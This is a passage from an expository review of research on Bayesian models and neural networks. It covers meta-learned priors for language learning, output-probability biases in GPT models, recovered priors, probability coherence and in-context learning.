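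In *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024), Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths extended the method beyond language to learning concepts from a few examples.

### A simplicity prior or a counter

To check whether the network had acquired the intended bias, McCoy and Griffiths left one building block at a time out of its practice material. Networks that had practised without recursion needed more examples to learn formal languages that require it, and removing synchrony hurt learning only for languages that require synchrony. The results for English only partly matched their prediction that synchrony would make a network more strongly expect a sentence it had just seen. The distilled networks did show more of this effect, but so did those that had practised without synchrony. McCoy and Griffiths concluded that distillation transfers the intended bias reliably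 within the kind of material used for practice, and less predictably outside it.

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, propose a different explanation even for formal languages. They suggest that earlier training gives the network useful mechanisms, such as a counter, which it can reuse during later training. On this view, the network has no particular preference for simple rules.

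To test this, they created 5,000 languages of varying complexity and changed how often the network trained on simple or complex ones. A Bayesian learner that favoured complex languages should generalise badly. After seeing a, aa and aaa, for example, it might conclude that the language contains only those three strings. But networks trained mostly on complex languages learned new languages just as well as those trained mostly on simple ones.

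Goodale and colleagues then meta-trained networks on a single language, shuffling which symbols stood for which between episodes. Practice on one well-chosen language could help as much as practice on 5,000, even though a network that copied the distribution of its practice languages should have expected that one language and failed on others. One such language was aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which consists of some number of a's, then the same number of b's, then the same number of c's. Languages that need only a small fixed memory, such as aⁿ, gave little benefit. The benefit vanished when the LSTMs were replaced with GRUs, a similar kind of network that earlier work had found unable to count in this way.

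These results are strong evidence against a distilled preference for simplicity, at least in this setting. The evidence for counters is less direct, because Goodale and colleagues did not look for them inside the networks, and their nine test languages included several on which counting helps. The experiment in which McCoy and Griffiths removed recursion is consistent with both explanations, because a network never trained on recursion would lack both a prior that favours it and the mechanism to carry it out.

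A counter is an inductive bias, since it makes some rules easier to learn than others. Goodale and colleagues accept that MAML may give a network a prior, but they doubt that it is the one the modeller specified, and they point out that Grant and colleagues' result does not guarantee that it is. This matters for the 2024 argument because a Bayesian model describes a network poorly if the network's success depends on something the model leaves out.

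### Longer training and longer strings

In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) object that the distilled network has no prior in the usual sense. A prior covers many hypotheses and, like weight decay, influences learning throughout, while MAML supplies only a starting point. When McCoy and Griffiths train the network on a new language, they minimise the ordinary loss, with no term for the prior.

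McCoy and Griffiths had stopped this training after 6 to 15 passes through the data, depending on the number of strings. Well and colleagues trained one of the 40 networks McCoy and Griffiths had published for 55 passes on sets of 10 or 100 strings. The loss on the training strings kept falling, but the loss on a million test strings rose, most clearly in languages where few test strings had appeared in training. The network was overfitting, which means it fit its training examples at the expense of new cases. A Bayesian learner normally resists overfitting however long it runs.

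One possible defence is that stopping training early makes the starting weights act as a prior. Well and colleagues answer that Grant and colleagues' exact result does not cover these networks, and that McCoy and Griffiths fixed the number of passes separately from the Bayesian model. But the early-stopping account predicts overfitting after longer training, since every extra step weakens the prior, as ten steps did in the one-weight example. The experiment therefore shows that the prior's influence depends on stopping early enough, but it cannot show that the network had no prior when McCoy and Griffiths stopped.

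Well and colleagues' other experiment tests generalisation more directly. The F-score uses only 25 strings from each side, and a network may have seen most of the common ones in training. They therefore tested the network on aⁿbⁿ (n a's followed by n b's). A learner that has the rule should predict the end of the string once the number of b's matches the number of a's. Yang and Piantadosi's learner finds the exact rule, which works for every n.

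| Training strings | Largest n in training | F-score | Largest n with the ending correctly timed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.68 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.84 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 1 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 1 | 45 |

With 1,000 training strings, the network had a perfect F-score but predicted the end of the string at the right point only up to n = 38. For larger n, it predicted the end too early, by a growing margin. More data barely helped, although LSTMs can represent the exact rule.

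After seeing ten strings with no n above 4, the network could still place the ending correctly at n = 51, so it had not simply memorised its examples. This suggests an imprecise counter of the kind Goodale and colleagues propose. Failures beyond 38 matter little in this test, because only about one string in five million is that long. But the network also did worse on common strings. When Well and colleagues weighted strings by how often they occur, its average loss per symbol after 1,000 training strings was 0.306, compared with an optimum of 0.273. It approximates the Bayesian learner, but less closely than the F-scores suggested.

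McCoy and Griffiths gave feedback on a draft of the comment but do not appear to have published a reply. McCoy's next paper on the subject, *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (Tenenbaum and McCoy, 2026), bears on the objection that a starting point is only one hypothesis. Tenenbaum and McCoy studied where training leads from meta-trained starting weights. In their simplest task, each rule alternates two numbers, as in "5 42 5 42". Meta-trained transformers learned such a rule in one step, with an average F-score of 1.00, while ordinary ones reached 0.06 after five steps.

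Tenenbaum and McCoy then added the trained weights for "1 5" to those for "2 6" and subtracted those for "2 5". The resulting network produced "1 6" without training on that rule. Across 100 such combinations, the average F-score was again 1.00. The arithmetic failed when the weights came from different meta-trained starting points, and it usually worked less well for networks that had trained on the same data in the ordinary way.

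They suggest that a network's inductive bias can depend partly on where training can easily take it, as well as on where it starts. The starting weights are then more like a prior than a single guess would be, because they put a whole family of rules within easy reach. This does not make them the intended prior, and Tenenbaum and McCoy have not yet shown that this arrangement causes the rapid learning.

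### Hybrid models that begin as a copy of a Bayesian model

The hybrid models that Lake and colleagues introduced in August 2026 avoid the problem of when to stop. They use the fixed-weight kind of meta-learning from the coin-flip experiments. To train one, a researcher draws a hypothesis from a Bayesian model's prior and uses it to generate some examples and a question. The network receives the examples and question together and learns to predict the answer. After enough training, its predictions should approach those the Bayesian model would make by averaging over all its hypotheses.

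In the number game, people judge which numbers a hidden program would produce. After 100,000 practice episodes, the network's predictions had a correlation of 0.997 with the Bayesian model's across 5,100 judgements. A network can therefore generalise very much like a particular Bayesian model, at least in a small domain and with ample practice on tasks from that model.

Lake and colleagues then train the copy on people's answers and stop when its predictions for a separate set of answers no longer improve. They applied the method to the number game, two kinds of category learning and a task with instructions in an invented language, using the same 30-million-parameter transformer design each time. The scores below are the logarithms of the probabilities that each model gave to people's answers in test data, so a score closer to zero is better. Scores are comparable only within a column.

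| Model | Number game | Logical categories | Simple categories | Invented instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model | −31,333 | −79,023 | −5,554 | not reported |
| Network trained only to copy it | −31,436 | −77,250 | −5,601 | −466 |
| Network trained only on people's answers | −31,465 | −106,926 | −5,925 | −1,654 |
| Network with both stages | −28,158 | −69,424 | −5,261 | −344 |

The two-stage networks predicted best on all four tasks. Networks that skipped the Bayesian stage predicted worst, by a wide margin on logical categories and invented instructions, so the Bayesian stage gave the networks something that the limited human data could not.

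This is good evidence that the two approaches work well together, but not that people follow Bayes' rule. Nothing in the second stage keeps the network close to the original prior or likelihood, or even to Bayesian inference, and its predictions improved as it moved away from them. Like McCoy and Griffiths, Lake and colleagues offer their procedure as a way to build models, not as an account of how people acquire their biases.

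## Explaining language models with Bayesian analysis, 2023 to 2026

Griffiths, Zhu and colleagues' second claim in the 2024 paper is that Bayesian models can help explain neural networks, because knowing the ideal solution to a problem is useful even if the system facing the problem does not compute it. Someone who knows that a cash register adds prices can predict most of its behaviour without opening it, and can recognise a wrong total as something that needs explaining.

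This matters most for commercial language models. Their developers often keep the weights and training data secret, which leaves outside researchers with little to study except the models' behaviour.

Li, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Gaussian Process Surrogate Models for Neural Networks*, tested the idea on small networks. A Gaussian process is a Bayesian model whose hypotheses are functions, and its prior can favour smooth curves or rapidly varying ones. They trained 20 networks to reproduce curves made of slow and fast waves, then looked for the prior that best fitted the networks' predictions. Early in training the fitted prior contained mainly slow waves, and faster ones appeared later. Other researchers had already found this bias towards slow waves by a different method, so the result is good evidence that the approach works. However, it can only find biases that the chosen family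 of priors can express. For example, it missed a sharp corner in the output of one type of network.

### Output probability and questions with one right answer

Large language models are far too complex for this treatment, but researchers do know what problem their training sets them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, started from next-word prediction. Given some input, a language model has to find the most probable continuation, and Bayes' rule splits that probability into two parts (∝ means "is proportional to"):

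P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The second part, P(output), is the output probability, meaning how probable the answer is as text, regardless of the question. A good predictor should favour common text when several continuations are possible. McCoy and colleagues predicted that the same bias would appear even when a question has only one right answer. A network estimates the likelihood imperfectly, so it gives some wrong answers a small likelihood above zero, and output probability then favours the common ones. If the estimates were perfect, every wrong answer would have a likelihood of zero and output probability would make no difference.

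Suppose a user asks a model to count a list of 29 letters, the model's imperfect reading of the list favours 29 over 30 by 0.6 to 0.4, and 30 is four times as common in text. Weighting by frequency gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for 29 and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for 30. The probability of 29 is then 0.6/2.2, or 27%, so the model will usually give the wrong answer. If its reading improves to 0.9 against 0.1, the probability of 29 rises to 69%. The bias towards common numbers should therefore fade as a model gets better at a task and return when the task gets harder.

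McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. For several of them, they took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some words to make a less probable set, and shuffled the words of that second set to make a very improbable one. In the cipher task, the model had to decode a message by moving each letter back 13 places in the alphabet. The counting figures below come from *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), a later review by some of the same researchers.

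| Task given to GPT-4 in 2023 | Accuracy when the right answer was probable | Accuracy when it was improbable |
|---|---|---|
| Counting letters (30 or 29) | 97% | 17% |
| Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Decoding a cipher | 51% | 13% |

GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly, so an inability to spell does not explain the failures. Its mistakes tended towards more familiar text. In one message, it decoded the invented name "Annathon" as "Annabeth".

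These results are good evidence for the prediction, which few people would have made by analogy with humans, because someone who can decode one message in a cipher can normally decode any other. But the experiments did not measure the likelihood, so the formula cannot be used to explain why accuracy fell to 17% rather than 60%. Any theory in which networks are biased toward familiar text would also predict a fall. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that the models calculate a prior and a likelihood.

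A more distinctive prediction was that rare output should cause trouble whenever a model is uncertain, but rare input only where the model needs experience with that particular text. Input probability did have weaker effects than output probability. When GPT-4 had to encode sentences with the cipher, its accuracy was 21% for probable sentences and 11% for improbable ones, and GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference.

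OpenAI also trained o1-preview, released in September 2024, to reason step by step before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that it did much better on many of the tasks but still had the bias. Its accuracy on ciphers ran from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable. Token counts can reveal difficulty that accuracy does not. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but it used far more tokens for the second-letter version.

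The pattern fits the formula, since reading the input better should weaken the prior's influence without removing it. However, the researchers attribute the improvement to reasoning training and the remaining bias to next-word prediction, and that explanation would have fitted almost any result between no change and no remaining bias. The figures also apply only to models from 2023 and 2024. If a newer model solves these tasks nearly every time, only harder versions or token counts could show whether the bias remains.

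### Recovering GPT-4's priors

In the 2024 paper, Griffiths, Zhu and colleagues tried to recover GPT-4's priors from its answers. They used a task that Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum had given to people in 2006. The participant learns how long something has lasted so far and predicts how long it will last in total.

If the participant comes across the event at a random moment, the time elapsed, t, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to the total, T, so the likelihood is 1/T for any T of at least t. A participant who has no idea of the scale can use the uninformative prior P(T) ∝ 1/T, which makes a total of 1 to 10 minutes as probable as one of 10 to 100. The posterior is then proportional to 1/T², and the probability that the total exceeds x is t/x, which equals one half when x = 2t. The best guess, taken as the value the true total is equally likely to be above or below, is therefore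 twice the time elapsed.

Some quantities, such as film takings, follow a power law, in which most values are small and a few are very large. With the prior P(T) ∝ 1/T^γ, the probability that the total exceeds x is (t/x)^γ, and the best guess becomes 2^(1/γ) × t. One of the priors recovered from GPT-4 had γ = 1.2, so the best guess is 1.78 × t instead of 2 × t.

The researchers asked GPT-4 about eight kinds of quantity, including cake baking times, the reigns of pharaohs and telephone waiting times, and inferred its priors from its predictions. The inferred prior for life spans was bell-shaped, with a mean of 78.9 years and a standard deviation of 9.5. The prior for film lengths had a mean of 111 minutes and a standard deviation of 37. With the life-span prior, the best guess of total life span is about 78 for a person of 18 and about 93 for a person of 90, while the doubling rule gives 36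 and 180.

Griffiths, Zhu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 had accurately learned many everyday distributions, much as people do, though they call the results preliminary. The method assumes that GPT-4's answers come from Bayesian inference, and it would produce some prior even if they didn't. The realistic values still give the conclusion some support, because nothing in the procedure forces the average life span to come out near 79. But the 2006 study was well known, and its questions may have been in GPT-4's training data.

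### Probability judgments that do not add up

A different test is whether a model's probabilities agree with one another. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events in 2025, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They asked about each event and each combination separately, then put the answers into sums that should equal zero. One of them was

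P(A) + P(B without A) − P(A or B) = 0

Sums of the models' answers deviated from zero in the same way as sums of people's answers. Sums with as many added terms as subtracted ones came out close to zero, while sums with extra added terms came out too high. When the researchers repeated a question, the models' answers varied most when they were around a 50% probability, as people's do.

Zhu had earlier helped to develop an explanation of the human errors called the Bayesian Sampler. It proposes that people imagine N instances, count how often the event occurs, and combine the count with a prior that pulls the estimate towards 50%. If the underlying probability is θ and the strength of the prior is β, the average judgement is

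(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

With N = 8 and β = 1, the average judgement is 0.8θ + 0.1. Suppose the underlying probabilities are 20% for rain, 10% for snow without rain, and 30% for rain or snow. These are coherent because 20 + 10 = 30. But the average judgements are 26%, 18% and 34%, and 26 + 18 − 34 leaves 10 percentage points instead of zero. The extra 0.1 appears in every judgement and cancels out only when the sum adds and subtracts the same number of terms.

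According to the Bayesian Sampler theory, incoherent answers are a sign of Bayesian inference from a small sample. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that a rival theory, in which people use ordinary probability theory but make random errors in counting, fits the models' answers equally well. They prefer the Bayesian Sampler because next-word prediction can be written as Bayesian inference, but writing it that way assumes that the order of the data doesn't matter, which is doubtful for words in a sentence.

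They also thought that incoherence was probably inherent in models trained this way, although the larger models were less incoherent. Newer evidence makes this less likely. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven recent models a related test. For example, a model sees a news source's record of past reports and a new claim, and gives the probability that the claim is true. In separate conversations, it gives the probability that the source is careful, the probability that the claim is true if the source is careful, and the probability that it is true if the source is careless. If those last three answers are 70%, 90% and 50%, the first should be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 78%.

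GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came within 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points of agreement on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. These errors varied from item to item, and the slight overall tendencies went in opposite directions in different models. A single bias common to all next-word predictors would not easily explain this pattern. However, Potash used a different rule of probability from the ones in the 2024 study, so the results are not directly comparable.

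Potash's results also support the broader claim that an ideal is useful for studying systems that fall short of it. In every model, less consistent answers were usually further from the truth. This is partly because two answers that disagree cannot both be right, but inconsistency still lets users spot unreliable answers without knowing the correct ones.

### Learning from examples in a prompt

Language models can learn a new task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. Some researchers had proposed that this is Bayesian inference. On this view, the model acquires a prior over tasks in training and uses the examples to infer which task it has been given.

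Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested the proposal on small transformers they trained. Each task was to predict a number that a hidden formula computed from eight others, given up to 16 noisy examples. They compared the transformers with two ideal learners, one whose prior contained only the formulas used in training and one whose prior covered all possible formulas. For example, if the formulas were straight lines and training included only slopes of 1 and 3, the first learner would settle on 3 when shown points from a line with slope 2.5, and the second would get close to 2.5.

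With up to about 64 training formulas, the transformers behaved like the first learner and did badly on new formulas. With more variety, they moved towards the second. Beyond a threshold of roughly 16,000 to 33,000 formulas, further training brought them even closer to the second learner, although the first would have had a lower loss on the training formulas. Raventós and colleagues call this non-Bayesian because the transformers departed from the ideal solution to their training problem. Their behaviour was still close to Bayesian inference with a broader prior. This is a problem for an approach that predicts behaviour from the training problem, because someone who knew the loss function and all the training data would have predicted the wrong prior.

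Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, offer an explanation based on rational analysis. They treat the two ideal learners as competing strategies, memorising and generalising, and apply Bayes' rule to the choice between them. Memorising fits the training data better, but it is more complex because it has to store every task. In simplified notation, the odds depend on

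log (odds of memorising) = c × N^(1−a) × ΔL − ΔC

N is the amount of training, ΔL is the advantage of memorising in average loss, and ΔC is the penalty for its extra complexity. The constants c and a describe how fast the evidence accumulates. If a = 0.5, c = 1, ΔL = 0.1 and ΔC = 10, the odds are even at N = 10,000. Doubling the penalty to 20 moves that point to N = 40,000. A network should therefore generalise at first and memorise later, and adding tasks should delay the switch to memorising more than proportionally.

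Both things happened in the experiments. After fitting three constants in each of three kinds of task, Wurgaft and colleagues could predict the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training (the average R², the share of variation explained, was 0.97 for the regression task). They conclude that researchers should ask under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. They added a preference for simplicity after Raventós and colleagues had published their result, but the theory then made new predictions that could have failed. That makes it much more than the kind of rescue that Mangalam objects to. Its main limitation is that the researchers knew both strategies in advance, and nobody has such a list for a commercial language model.

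Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested real language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models. Their test used the fact that a Bayesian learner cannot learn anything, on average, from data it has made up, so they did not need to know the prior. In the earlier coin example, the probability of another head after 3 heads in 4 flips was 2/3. If the learner imagines one more flip, the probability becomes 5/7 after an imagined head and 4/7 after an imagined tail. The average is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7, which is 2/3 again.

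The researchers gave each model a series of random outcomes, let it continue the series many times, and checked whether its average prediction drifted. After 50 coin flips, most models passed when they generated another 25, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common when the models generated 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed when the data were short descriptions of patients.

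Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. Their case against exact Bayesian inference on this kind of data is convincing, because with so many observations almost any reasonable prior leads to the same predictions. Their case against approximate inference is weaker. Small errors add up over a long series, so they concentrated on short ones and allowed for some error. They also suggest that the extra training that turns a language model into an assistant may have made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 worse at the coin task than one of the older GPT-3 models.

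### A wider programme and a possible test

Griffiths, Zhu, McCoy and ten other researchers extended the second claim to all three of Marr's levels in a review (Ku et al.). They place Bayesian models and tests of coherence at the computational level. They borrow methods from cognitive psychology for the algorithmic level, including word-association tests. In one such test, GPT-4 often paired "Julia" with home and "Ben" with management, although it warned against stereotypes when asked directly whether women are poor managers. For the implementation level, they compare methods from neuroscience with experiments that alter a network's internal activity. Much of this programme would still apply if language models were nothing like Bayesian reasoners.

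The Bayesian part is hard to refute as Ku and colleagues state it because, as in the 2024 paper, departures from the ideal are treated as informative too. The failures that Falck and colleagues found and the incoherent probabilities therefore do not count against it. The claim is that Bayesian analysis is useful, so the evidence against it would be that the analysis repeatedly made wrong predictions, or that it predicted nothing that a simpler theory could not.

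Researchers could test the priors recovered from GPT-4 fairly strictly, because a prior should carry over from one question to another. The life-span prior implies that only about 2% of people die before 60. Researchers could ask GPT-4 directly what share of people die before that age, then ask similar questions about film lengths and the other quantities. Answers close to what the priors imply would show that the priors describe something the model had learned about the world. If the answers were usually far off, the priors would only summarize how it responds to one kind of question.
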